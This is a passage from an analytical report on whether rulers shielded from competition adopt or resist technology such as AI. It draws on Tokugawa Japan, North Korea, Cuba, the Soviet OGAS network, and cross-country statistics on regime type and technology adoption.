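Japan before Perry is the standard example of a country that could safely resist change. Portuguese traders brought firearms in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The Tokugawa shoguns then ended the civil wars, restricted gun-making and closed the country to most foreigners. In 1979 Noel Perrin popularized the story as one in which the Japanese gave up guns and returned to swords.

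Historians have objected that the Japanese never gave up guns. Domains kept arsenals and gunnery schools, and farmers owned large numbers of guns for hunting and for scaring wild boar off their crops. But improvement stalled, and much of the country was still using matchlocks, fired with a lit cord, long after European armies had replaced them.

Scholars also dispute how much guns explain. *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparison of Europe and Japan, suggests that the view of gunpowder as the main cause of change is popular partly because it is simple, and that its critics have not agreed on an alternative. De Re Militari's review of *Firearms*, a global history of guns, criticizes the book for neglecting politics, since European firearms improved while European states were getting stronger. Politics also came first in Japan, where the shoguns had made the peace that left them little need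 for better guns.

With those corrections, the case still supports Dafoe's condition about competition. Perry arrived 238 years after the last great battle of the civil wars. That delay was temporary on the scale of world history, but it was long enough for the shoguns who lived and died during it. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas considers whether premodern examples like this apply to modern technology, and gives them some weight as evidence that societies have more options than people assume. Japan's case deserves only modest weight, because the country owed its freedom to distance, and steamships removed much of that protection.

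### What the rulers handed over

A tsar who relied on a general staff, or a sultan who relied on a foreign ministry, gave up decisions that he or his favourites used to make. In that sense, the four cases are evidence that foreign rivalry can push even an absolute ruler to delegate to someone more competent. But these rulers always delegated to people. Reform replaced courtiers and landlords with trained officers, engineers and clerks, and usually lengthened the chain of people involved in a decision. AI could shorten that chain or remove it, and nothing in the nineteenth century shows how a ruler would respond to that choice.

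Rulers largely kept their formal supremacy after the change. Japan's 1889 constitution declared the emperor sacred and gave him command of the armed forces, while the revolution's leaders governed in his name. The loss of real power was not always permanent. Ottoman ministers deposed a sultan in 1876 and introduced a constitution, but Sultan Abdülhamid II suspended parliament two years later and ruled in person for three decades.

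Officers trained in the Ottoman Empire's modern military schools forced Sultan Abdulhamid II to restore the constitution in 1908, and he lost his throne the next year. In China, the soldiers who mutinied at Wuchang in 1911 belonged to the New Army, which the Qing dynasty had created to save itself, and the provincial assemblies created by its last reforms helped overthrow it. In Russia, Nicholas II abdicated in 1917 after his senior generals advised him to. Reform had given organization, education and weapons to people with their own ambitions and grievances. The people who run a ruler's AI systems could end up in the same position.

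The preference for weapons over other technology suggests that a threatened ruler will feel the pressure to adopt AI first in the armed forces. A slow permit office has no effect on battles that he can see, but it may still matter. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use electricity as a guide to AI. They argue that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly, after a delay, and largely by making the civilian economy more productive, and that armies gain the most when they can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. If AI follows that pattern, a ruler who buys military systems abroad and leaves the rest of the state unchanged would repeat the Qing court's mistake and might not find out for years.

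The main reason for caution in applying these cases to AI is time. The responses took between five and fifty-nine years, and most began only after a lost war. AI improves so quickly that a ruler who waits for a defeat may be much further behind by the time it comes. On the other hand, conquest has become rarer since 1945, so that defeat may never come.

### The missing cases

Russia, Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire are famous because they were large, faced dramatic threats and left good records. In *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, pseudoerasmus (2014) adds Iran's Reza Shah and Egypt's Sa'id Pasha to the list of rulers who tried to modernize, and points out that among these non-Western reformers only Japan transformed its institutions, imported Western technology and kept its economy growing. The wider list suggests that threats lead rulers to attempt reform but do not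 ensure that it succeeds, which would be easy to miss from Japan's case alone.

States that refused to change and disappeared are easy to forget. Korea's regent kept out Western trade in the 1860s, and his forces drove off a French expedition. Japan forced Korea to open to trade in 1876 and annexed it in 1910. Counting more such states would strengthen Dafoe's argument, since they did lose out to competitors, but it would weaken any claim that threatened rulers reliably adapt.

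Rulers who never faced such a test are also missing, and they matter most to the insulation argument. The Rana family governed Nepal as hereditary prime ministers from 1846, kept the country largely closed and discouraged schooling for ordinary people. They supplied soldiers to the British, who had no wish to replace them. The Ranas fell in 1951, four years after the British left India.

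## How North Korea, Cuba and the Soviet Union fared with outdated technology

If foreign rivals reliably destroyed countries that fell behind, many states would have died, and before 1945 many did. Tanisha Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) counts a state as dead once it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, one state died every three years on average, or more than forty in total, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently, as enemy armies sacked their capitals and annexed their land.

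Few states have been taken over by others since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 and lost it within seven months. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, though the United States took no territory. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset* uses different criteria and includes a hundred states that other lists leave out, but it finds a similar curve in the number of states, with 134 in 1816, a low in 1912 and growth since 1945.

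Fazal gives most of the credit to a norm against conquest. The leaders who built the postwar order thought that most wars, including the one they had just fought, were about land, so they used the UN Charter to ban taking it by force. Newly independent countries made similar commitments when they founded regional organizations. She adds that nuclear weapons made the great powers wary of war, and that trade let countries buy resources they would once have had to seize.

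Even before 1945, it isn't clear that backwardness killed states. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argued that buffer states between two rivals were especially at risk, because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland disappeared this way between 1772 and 1795. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, finds that states that won their conflicts did not survive longer, which is odd if competition mainly weeds out the weak. A review from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, adds that defeat did raise the risk of death. It also reports that the postwar norm seems to have protected recognized states less than it protected groups that hold territory without recognition, though the findings as a whole fit a world with rules better than one in which only power counts.

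A state can survive its ruler's overthrow, and secure borders can make a ruler careless. Drawing on work by the political scientist Boaz Atzili, Fazal writes that Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in Zaire in 1965, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend the frontier. In 1997, rebels supported by Rwanda and Uganda crossed the country and overthrew him. Zaire changed its name but kept its borders, so a count of states that ceased to exist would not include his overthrow.

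In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal thought the norm against conquest was crumbling. She called Russia's invasion of Ukraine an outlier because Russia tried to take the whole country, but she expected other powers to be tempted if Russia kept even part of it. The norm has never protected rulers as well as it protects borders. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without annexing any territory. A weak regime today probably has more to fear from an enemy that wants to replace it than from one that wants its land.

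### North Korea's selective backwardness

North Korea publishes no official economic statistics, so South Korea's central bank estimates them from intelligence and trade data. Its latest estimate, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*, is that output grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025 to about $26.6 billion. Income per head was about 1.87 million won, or $1,300, which NewsTomato's *North Korea's Economy Grew 3.5% Last Year* (2026) puts at one twenty-eighth of the South's level. The North was probably richer than the South in the 1960s.

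The Kim family has ruled throughout this decline. It survived the end of Soviet aid and then, in the 1990s, a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The economy shrank again for three years from 2020, when the government sealed the borders against covid, but it is now larger than in 2017, when UN sanctions tightened, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). Much of the recovery comes from Russia, which has given money, food and energy in exchange for North Korean troops and munitions. EconoTimes' *North Korea's economy grows 3.5% for third year of expansion* reports that South Korea's central bank thinks these weapons exports have raised steel output.

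Some of the backwardness is deliberate. Millions of North Koreans have mobile phones, but the phones connect to a domestic network, and only a small elite can reach the global internet. In 2025 the BBC examined a phone smuggled out of the country. It took a screenshot every five minutes, stored it in a folder the user could not open, and replaced South Korean slang as the user typed.

The regime is far more willing to fund technology that protects it. It tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017 and has missiles that can probably reach the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had about fifty warheads in 2025. Its hackers are also among the most successful thieves in the world. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. That is more than 5 per cent of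 the country's annual output, although thieves lose a good part of what they steal when they convert it into money they can spend.

Selective buying of this kind failed the Qing court, but it has worked better for North Korea because a nuclear force doesn't need a large economy behind it. Unlike a navy, which has to match the enemy's, a nuclear force only has to be able to destroy a few cities after being attacked. A very poor country can manage that if it puts the weapons ahead of everything else.

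Kim Jong Un has since added AI to the favoured technologies. In March 2025 he watched tests of attack drones that state media described as using new AI, and he said that unmanned systems and AI should have top priority in modernizing the armed forces. He repeated this at another drone test that September. State media are the only source for the AI, and a photograph of a drone hitting a vehicle can't show what its software does. The drone may choose its own target, which would be delegation, or it may only track a target that a soldier has picked. Still, North Korea let AI into its army even though few governments are better able to keep a technology out.

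### A nuclear strike without Kim's order

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear weapons that gives Kim sole command of them and all the decisive powers. A command body whose members he appoints assists him. But the same article says that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", according to an existing plan, against targets that include the enemy's own command. The previous law, from 2013, allowed nuclear weapons to be used only on the supreme commander's final order.

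Kim needs the exception because he has kept so much authority for himself. If nobody else can order a launch, an enemy could disarm North Korea by killing him or cutting his communications. South Korea has openly prepared to strike the North's leadership in a war, and its missiles would arrive within minutes. Because the response is settled beforehand, an attacker gains much less by killing Kim.

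The arrangement is also risky for Kim, because officers who can fire without his order could do so by mistake or for their own reasons. The Kims have spent decades making sure that no general holds independent power. He reduced the risk by allowing the exception only when he would already be losing control.

The law mentions neither computers nor AI. "Automatically" could mean a machine that launches missiles or a few officers with standing orders, and other nuclear states have handled the same problem in their own ways. Outsiders don't know whether the arrangement exists, since the announcement alone might deter an attack. The law is therefore poor evidence about AI, but it is fairly good evidence about when rulers delegate. Kim guards his personal authority very closely, yet he publicly gave up the final decision in the one case where waiting for him could be fatal. If he comes to believe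 that officers are also too slow, or too likely to hesitate, he'll have the same reason to replace them with a machine.

### Cuba without a patron

Cuba has no deterrent of its own. Soviet nuclear missiles stood on the island for a few weeks in 1962, and President Kennedy conditionally offered not to invade in return for their removal. For most of the next three decades, the Soviet Union bought Cuban sugar at high prices and supplied cheap oil. When the aid ended, Cuba's economy shrank by about a third between 1990 and 1993. Fidel Castro stayed in power, and from 2000 Venezuela became Cuba's new patron, sending oil in return for the work of Cuban doctors and security advisers.

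Since then, emigration has removed many of the people who might have rebelled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Inside Cuba's Mass Exodus* reports that 1.6 million people have left since 2020 by the official count, or 2.75 million, about a quarter of the population, by a leading Cuban demographer's estimate. The older population that remains may no longer be able to produce the mass protests that the Trump administration hopes for. Emigration has also caused a shortage of workers. One farm east of Havana used to employ two hundred people and now has two dozen, half of them over sixty. Its manager has money to hire more but can't find anyone to take the jobs.

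The Cuban government lets people leave, unlike the communist governments of Eastern Europe before 1989, as Týden.cz's *Kubu opustilo loni na čtvrt milionu lidí* (2026) points out. The money that emigrants send home is an important source of income. People who stay and complain risk prison. Calvo's *Cuba alcanzó un récord de 1.353 presos políticos* (2026) reports that the campaign group Prisoners Defenders counted a record 1,353 political prisoners in the autumn of 2026. The 39 new cases in one month included teenagers with cognitive disabilities whom prosecutors accused of sedition, and a family who had protested from the roof of their house.

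Neither repression nor emigration could replace the oil. President Trump cut off the island's supplies in January 2026, the month of Maduro's capture. By mid-October, the national grid had collapsed eight times that year, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026). Economists at the University of Havana expected output to fall again in 2026, according to Fernandez's *Economy Experts from University of Havana Predict Another Economic Downturn for Cuba* (2026). In November, President Miguel Díaz-Canel acknowledged that people wanted fewer blackouts and more food from his government's 176 reforms, but he gave no date for either, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Leader Says People Want Fewer Blackouts* (2026).

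The US and Cuban governments have been in contact all year but describe the contacts differently. Cuba's envoy in Washington said in October that there were no formal negotiations. That month, The Atlantic reported that talks through Raúl Castro's grandson had stalled over an American demand for Díaz-Canel's removal (Vasquez, 2026, *U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition*). A Spanish newspaper then reported that Trump was considering an air assault with thousands of troops, though neither he nor the Pentagon had authorized an attack (Ashalem de Andres, 2026, *Trump weighing air assault on Cuba involving thousands of troops*). On 4 December, Trump said that Cuba would soon be free and that its leaders were running out of resources and calling all the time. The same day, a light aircraft dropped leaflets over Havana demanding free elections. As of 5 December, there was no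 deal and Díaz-Canel's government was still in place (Elia, 2026, *Trump: «Cuba pronto será libre»*).

So the regime is badly shaken, and outdated technology is part of the reason. Deccan Chronicle's *Agony in Cuba Amid Third Nationwide Blackout in Six Months* (2026) explains that Cuba's power plants are old and break down often, and that the country was struggling to supply electricity before January. A country with newer plants and more solar power would have coped better. But the shock was political. Washington stopped the fuel, and even a new oil-fired plant can't run without it. No rival has overtaken Cuba by running its ministries faster or making better decisions. The regime had been far behind for decades, and it came close to collapse when it lost its patron while a hostile great power ninety miles away wanted it gone.

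### The network that Soviet ministries blocked

The Soviet Union was much stronger than Cuba or North Korea, and it had a serious plan to let computers do much of its administration. The historian Slava Gerovitch described the plan in *InterNyet* (2008), and Benjamin Peters covered it at greater length in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

Planners in Moscow decided what factories should make and who should supply them. Each new product made the plan more complicated, since a tractor needs steel, tyres and glass, and each of those needs its own inputs. Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, warned in the early 1960s that if nothing changed, planning would occupy the entire adult population by 1980.

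Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, had already proposed in 1959 that civilian planners share the computer networks the armed forces were building. His report also criticized the defence ministry for its slow progress with computers. The ministry rejected the idea, and Kitov lost his post and his Party membership.

Glushkov started with better connections. In 1962 he won the support of Alexei Kosygin, a deputy premier who would soon be premier, and by 1964 he had drafted the plan later known as OGAS, from the Russian for a national automated system for collecting and processing information. A main centre in Moscow would connect to a hundred or more centres in large cities, and those would connect to about 20,000 smaller ones in factories and offices. A factory would enter its stocks and output locally, and planners anywhere in the country could use the figures at once. Glushkov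 also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, until the president of the Academy of Sciences advised him to drop the idea as too controversial. He estimated that the plan would cost at least 20 billion roubles and told Kosygin that it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes put together.

The Soviet Central Statistical Administration was the first to object to OGAS, the planned national computer network, because collecting economic data was its job. It spent years revising and cutting the draft. The finance ministry then opposed the plan too. When the Politburo considered OGAS in October 1970, neither Kosygin nor Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, attended. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where computers switched the lights and music on and off to make the hens lay more eggs, which he thought was the sort of work computers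 should do. The Politburo dropped the national network and let each ministry build its own computer systems.

Much of this account comes from Glushkov, who dictated his memories shortly before he died in 1982 and was not neutral about Garbuzov. But the results support him. During the 1970s ministries and factories installed hundreds of separate systems, often with incompatible machines and software. A ministry with its own computers could plan more efficiently and still keep its figures from everyone else. The armed forces did not share their networks either. Peters writes that the Americans built the ARPANET, an early computer network, with state money and cooperation between researchers, while Soviet institutions fought each other like competing businesses.

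OGAS, the proposed Soviet computer network for managing the economy, might have failed anyway. A factory manager who admitted that he could produce more received a higher target the next year, so managers hid their spare capacity. The network could have simply sent their false figures to Moscow faster. If it had instead exposed the hidden capacity, managers would have had even more reason to sabotage it.

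The failure of OGAS is evidence against the idea that an insulated ruler simply decides whether to delegate. Its opponents were officials whose place in the decision chain it threatened, not voters or competing firms. They feared that a useful technology would take away their power, a fear that Acemoglu and Robinson's model attributes to the ruler. A leader who cared enough about the network could perhaps have overruled them, as Stalin had overruled and shot officials in the 1930s, but Kosygin and Brezhnev did not care enough. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had warned in 1962 that cybernetics might give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage. Yet even intense rivalry with the United States did not get the network past the finance minister.

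### How far backwardness drove Gorbachev's reforms

By the 1980s, people in Moscow who worked with weapons could see that Soviet technology lagged behind American technology. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that modern military power depended on computers. He said American children were growing up with them, while many offices in the Soviet defence ministry had none. Ogarkov did not think his country could catch up without an economic revolution, and he wondered whether that was possible without a political revolution.

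Mikhail Gorbachev became Party leader in March 1985. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that the decline he inherited left him little room to continue existing policies. Economic growth had slowed to about 2 per cent a year, and the armed forces consumed perhaps 15 per cent of output or more, against about 6 per cent in the United States. Western companies were also spreading research and production across several countries, and the Soviet bloc had almost no part in this. Gorbachev's early policies fit their argument. Within three months he had called a conference on scientific and technical progress, and then directed investment into machine-building.

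Robert English replied in 2002 that the same decline could have produced a different policy. Other men in the Politburo might well have chosen tighter discipline and colder relations with the West, while Gorbachev had spent years among intellectuals who wanted the country to open up. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), the historian Stephen Kotkin describes the Soviet Union of 1985 as lethargic but stable, and argues that it could have kept declining for quite some time.

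The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Falling behind explains fairly well why the Soviet leadership wanted a reformer, but it explains much less about what Gorbachev did next. Oil prices fell by about half in 1986, which hurt a government that depended on oil for foreign currency. Officials also stalled his economic changes, much as they had stalled Glushkov's. Gorbachev tried to go around them with a freer press and then, in 1989, with contested elections. These reforms gave nationalists in the republics a way to organize. The country broke up in 1991 even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and no foreign army was attacking it.

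The technology lag therefore gave Soviet leaders a reason to reform, but it did not by itself cause the Soviet collapse. Gorbachev became easy to remove because he tried to catch up. A leader who had accepted the lag might have stayed in power into the 1990s, with the country falling further behind each year.

### What allows a stagnant regime to last

Nuclear weapons give a regime the best protection against a foreign enemy, though they are of little use against its own people or generals. The United States has threatened both Cuba and North Korea for decades, and in 2026 it is considering an attack on Cuba, which has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But nuclear weapons deter an attack only if they can survive a first strike. Better sensors, and AI that analyzes their data, could make it easier to find missile launchers hidden in tunnels and forests. A regime that wants to avoid new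 technology would then have to modernize its arsenal just to keep its deterrent.

A patron pays for what a backward economy can't produce, but may withdraw its support for reasons the client can't influence. Cuba lost one patron in 1991 and another in 2026. North Korea's earnings from Russia depend largely on a war that will end some day. But North Korea also has the support of China, which accounts for most of its trade and doesn't want a collapsing state on its border.

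Closed borders matter less to a regime's survival than one might expect. North Korea uses them to stop people from leaving or learning how others live, while Cuba's government has stayed in power partly by letting its critics go. The economist Albert Hirschman long thought that emigration weakens protest in this way, but in 1989 the sight of East Germans leaving through Hungary led those who stayed to protest. An open border may help Cuba's government only as long as people see leaving as an individual choice.

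A great power can have nuclear weapons, but no larger economy could support it as a client. It is also likely to have ambitions that a small regime can do without. The Kims want to remain in power, and they don't need to defend allies or match a rival to do so. Soviet leaders wanted parity with the United States, dependent governments in Eastern Europe and influence on several continents, all of which required them to keep up with Western technology. A ruler in their position could choose to fall behind without being conquered, but he would have to give up much of what made the country a great power, and perhaps his claim to rule it.

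Giving up ambitions is dangerous too. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw some of them from Eastern Europe. Within thirteen months communist parties had lost their monopoly on power from Poland to Bulgaria, because their leaders could no longer count on Soviet tanks.

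## Statistical evidence on technology adoption by regime type

Japan, North Korea and the Soviet Union show that rulers without competitive elections have both rushed into new technology and blocked it, but a handful of famous cases can't show which is more common. Researchers comparing many countries have found that democracies usually adopt new technology faster, which seems to fit the insulation argument. However, much of that lead comes from democracies being richer, and the researchers count machines, users or patents, not the decisions handed over to technology.

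### How the internet spread

The internet makes a good test because dictators had reason to want the economic growth it could bring, but also to fear that it would give citizens uncensored news and an easy way to organize. *The Digital Divide* (Milner 2006) describes how governments could slow its spread without banning it. Jordan used taxes and a telephone monopoly to keep the price high, and Cuba gave access mainly to a few public institutions. In Turkey, which was more democratic, some members of parliament proposed a closed national network, but the public showed little interest and the government dropped the idea.

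Milner used data on internet users from 1991 to 2001 and measured regime type mainly by the Polity score, which runs from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. In a sample of 139 countries, each extra point was associated with about 3 per cent more users the following year, after controlling for income, population, urbanization and the worldwide growth of the internet. If that effect compounds over the whole scale, a full democracy would have nearly twice as many users as a complete autocracy. Two other measures of democracy gave the same pattern.

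She meant her statistical model to compare each country only with itself over time, so that fixed features such as geography or culture could not distort the result. But Paul Allison and Richard Waterman had shown in 2002 that this type of model doesn't fully remove the effects of such features. Some of the 3 per cent may therefore reflect lasting differences between democracies and autocracies.

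Her figures for 2000 allow a simpler check.

| Income group | Internet users in democracies, 2000 | Internet users in autocracies, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor countries | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle-income countries | 6% | 2% |
| Rich countries | nearly 30% | 17% |
| All countries | 12% | 2% |

In the bottom row, democracies have six times as many users as autocracies, partly because most autocracies were poor or middle-income. If each type of regime had a third of its countries in each income group, the democratic average would be (0.5 + 6 + 30)/3, or about 12 per cent, and the autocratic average (0.3 + 2 + 17)/3, or about 6 per cent. This twofold difference is still large, though the income groups are broad and the richest democracies were probably richer than most of the rich autocracies.

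Democracies' lead in internet use did not last everywhere. Milner put internet use in Saudi Arabia below 1 per cent in 2000, and nearly everyone there is online now. The Saudi monarchy did not have to hold elections for this to happen. It learned to filter and monitor the internet, and so had less to fear from it.

Political institutions also seem to matter less for some technologies than for others. Andonova Zuleta and Díaz Serrano (2006), in *Political institutions and the development of telecomunications*, compared three telecommunications services and found a much smaller effect for mobile phones than for the other two. One likely reason is that a mobile operator doesn't have to lay a cable to every house, so it has less money to lose if the government seizes the network.

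### When an old technology has defenders

People other than rulers also block technology. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005), a working paper published as an article in 2009, examines businesses that lose out when a new product arrives. It tracks twenty technologies in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001.

"Lobbies and Technology Diffusion" argues that producers of an old technology will pay politicians to obstruct a new one only if obstruction has a chance of working. The telegraph cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so lobbying could not have saved the couriers. Steamships, however, were only about 20 per cent faster than the best sailing ships as late as 1893, so a builder of sailing ships could gain a lot from a few years of regulation against steamships. If lobbying matters, political institutions should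 therefore affect the spread of steamships more than the spread of the telegraph.

The results support this, but they don't show a general democratic advantage. Comin and Hobijn scored democracy on a ten-point scale and held income, schooling, electricity production and other political institutions constant. For technologies without a close predecessor, such as the telegraph, each extra point of democracy was associated with a level of use 0.11 lower, or roughly 10 per cent for the majority of technologies, which they measured in logarithms. For technologies with a close predecessor, such as the steamship, the estimate is 0.13 higher, which leaves 0.02, or practically no difference. Comin and Hobijn don't try to explain the lower use in the first group, because their test concerns only the difference between the two groups.

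That difference also depends on how it is estimated. Using only changes within countries over time reduced it from 0.13 to 0.05, and it was no longer statistically significant.

Military rule had a bigger effect. Comin and Hobijn estimate that a military regime had about half the expected level of use of a technology with a close predecessor. However, only about 2 per cent of their country records come from military regimes. Their longest example is Japan, which had caught up with France in telephones per head by the early 1930s, then fell behind under its military government and did not catch up again until 1960. They blame domestic producers who persuaded the government to keep foreign companies out. But Japan was also at war from 1937 and lost much of its industry to bombing, which must explain some of the gap.

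In a government ministry, the officials are the old technology that automation would replace. The Soviet officials who gradually weakened Glushkov's plan for a computer network resisted it much as a sailing-ship lobby would resist steamships. Comin and Hobijn's data can't show how common such obstruction is, because only one of the twenty technologies, industrial robots, mainly saves labour, and factories bought those, not ministries.

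### Productivity and invention

In another explanation, modeled by the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen in 2015, a dictator restricts civil liberties and the flow of information to survive, even though this slows the economy and leaves him with less to spend. New methods then spread more slowly because people can't discuss them freely. Knutsen tested the idea on more than a hundred countries, with some records going back to the nineteenth century. He found that democracies had faster growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth not explained by extra workers and capital. The result held when he allowed for fixed differences between countries and for the possibility that growth causes democracy.

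Total factor productivity is an indirect measure of technology, since it also rises when a country repeals a bad tax or has a good harvest. The model is more useful for studying insulation, because it predicts that dictators are harsher when their hold on office is insecure. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, the least secure rulers adopt new technology quickly. In both models, a ruler who is safe in office has little reason to hold technology back.

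In Knutsen's model, dictators also restrict more when they can't tell politically dangerous information from economically useful information. AI is good at sorting text. If it lets a censor remove calls to protest and leave engineering manuals alone, the model implies that a dictator can safely let more through.

Research on invention is more divided. The philosopher Karl Popper thought open criticism helps a society find and correct its mistakes, and economists have derived from this the hypothesis that democracy causes innovation. Gao, Zang and colleagues (*Does democracy cause innovation?*, 2017) tested the hypothesis on countries around the world, using several methods and measures of innovation, and found no support for it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (*The impacts of democracy on innovation*) used patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017, and later researchers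 cite their work as evidence of a positive effect. Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (*Democracy's limited impact on innovation*, 2024) found little effect among developing countries.

*Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) tries to reconcile the mixed results. It concludes that democracy affects innovation indirectly, mainly through how a society processes information and less through pro-market institutions. This conclusion is close to both Popper's argument and Knutsen's.

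Simple comparisons still favour democracies on innovation. In one published by LSE, non-democratic countries had clearly lower innovation scores on the whole, but China and Vietnam were well above the fitted line. Where a technology is invented hardly matters for delegation, because a ruler who wants software to issue permits can buy it from a foreign company, as most governments do with most technology.

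### Why these comparisons can mislead

Rich countries are more often democratic, as the internet figures show, and one way to separate the effects of income and democracy is to compare countries with the same income. *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, a 2019 article by Acemoglu and three colleagues, argues that democracy itself makes countries richer. If so, comparing countries at equal incomes removes part of democracy's effect on technology adoption. Acemoglu and his colleagues also warn that democracies differ from other countries in history and culture, which no one can fully measure, and that a country's democracy score sometimes changes when its actual level of democracy has not.

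An average for all autocracies is also a poor guide to any one of them, because the category is so broad. Milner's averages by regime count every country below 6 on the Polity scale as an autocracy, which groups flawed electoral systems with absolute monarchies. Knutsen's *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (2018) used records from more than 180 states and territories, some going back to 1789, and found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies.

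Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, split about 170 countries into democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian practices. Hybrid regimes had roughly 20 per cent lower income per head, a gap that is not visible in a two-way split. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that rulers with an intermediate hold on power are the ones who block technology, but doesn't confirm it, because income is not a direct measure of technology adoption and a hybrid regime may have a very secure ruler.

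Polity scores measure how a country chooses its leader, what limits the leader's power and how freely people can compete in politics. They don't measure insulation. A king with oil revenue and a loyal army can have the same score as a general who expects a coup next month, though the king is far better insulated. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of regime type would therefore leave much of the insulation argument untested.

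Official statistics add further errors. The economist Luis Martínez compared reported growth with satellite measurements of night-time light, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35 per cent. If an autocracy overstates its income, its technology use will look too low for its wealth, but if it overstates its number of internet users, its technology use will look too high. Nobody knows which error is bigger in a given country.

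### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who use generative AI, based on activity on its own products and adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Its estimates for the end of 2025 were 24.7 per cent in the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South, which suggests that income affects adoption.

Among the richest countries, regime type predicts AI use much less well. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, had the highest rate, at 64.0 per cent. Singapore, where the same party has governed since 1959, had 60.9 per cent, Norway 46.4 per cent and the United States 28.3 per cent. Adjusted for prices, income per head in the Emirates is somewhat below the American level, yet its rate of AI use was more than twice as high.

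The Emirates led Norway by 17.6 points in AI use among residents, but Norway led the United States, another rich democracy, by 18.1. Factors other than regime type can therefore produce a gap at least as large as the one between the Emirates and Norway. Small, rich, highly connected countries generally do well on this measure. Close to nine in ten residents of the Emirates are also foreigners, many of whom came to work in business, so the figure mostly reflects their use of AI and is almost no evidence about the government's own AI programme.

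Usage figures from AI companies are weakest for the autocracies that matter most. Chinese users rely heavily on domestic products that Microsoft can't observe directly. Anthropic also publishes data on use by country, but it doesn't offer its Claude models in China or Russia.

All these figures measure how many people use AI, not how much they delegate to it. If every clerk in a ministry uses a chatbot to tidy up letters, the ministry has an adoption rate of 100 per cent but may not have delegated a single decision. Another ministry might have no chatbots but use one old program to settle every benefit claim. Counts of the countries that buy armed drones don't measure delegation either, because a human can pilot a drone.

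### Six AI systems in six countries

Studying individual systems can give a better idea of who really decides. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, published in June 2026, compares six systems: licence-plate cameras in the United States, police facial-recognition vans in Britain, a program that screened welfare applicants for fraud in Amsterdam, the Israeli army's Lavender system for identifying targets in Gaza, a police platform in Xinjiang, and a system for paying by face on the Moscow metro. The researchers traced each one from the first idea to its current use. They expected the features that help a government act in an authoritarian way to differ significantly between regimes, but found that these features don't correspond neatly to regime type.

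Even in a country with competitive elections, a rule that a person must check a machine's output may not prevent delegation. The Israeli army stated that analysts verify Lavender's targets against international law and its own directives, but investigative reporters found that some analysts spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Such brief approval is delegation as this report uses the term. American police have to record why they search the licence-plate database, but many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to use.

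The surveillance platform in Xinjiang collects biometric, medical, location and phone data on the Uyghur minority, and some of the cameras feeding it use advanced image recognition. But it flags people for detention using fairly simple rules rather than a learned model's predictions. Officials can delegate a decision to simple rules as completely as they can to a more sophisticated system.

Amsterdam's system was the only one that officials formally scrapped, after tests showed that it was biased and performed worse than the method it was meant to replace. Less information was available about oversight of the Chinese, Russian and Israeli military systems than about oversight of the rest.

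The comparison can't show how common these patterns are. The researchers chose six systems, one from each country, that were used for surveillance, policing or similar control and had enough documentation in English. They looked for features that enable abuse and left the features that restrain it for later work. The six cases are enough to disprove the idea that only autocracies let safeguards turn into formalities, but too few to show whether autocracies do so more often.

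### What regime type predicts

In 2000, democracies had about twice the internet use of autocracies with roughly the same income. That is probably close to the largest gap in adoption that regime type can predict, because the internet threatened dictators more directly than most technologies do. For many of the technologies Comin and Hobijn studied, democracy's effect on adoption was close to zero or slightly negative.

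State capacity, a government's ability to collect taxes and carry out its policies, narrows the difference further, at least for economic growth. Knutsen (2013), in *Democracy, State Capacity, and Economic Growth*, found that democracy helped growth in sub-Saharan Africa, where many states are weak. An earlier version of the paper reports that the benefit was larger in weak states worldwide. If technology adoption follows the same pattern, a poor dictatorship with a weak bureaucracy will probably lag behind a comparable democracy. For a rich, well-run autocracy, regime type gives almost no basis for a forecast either way.

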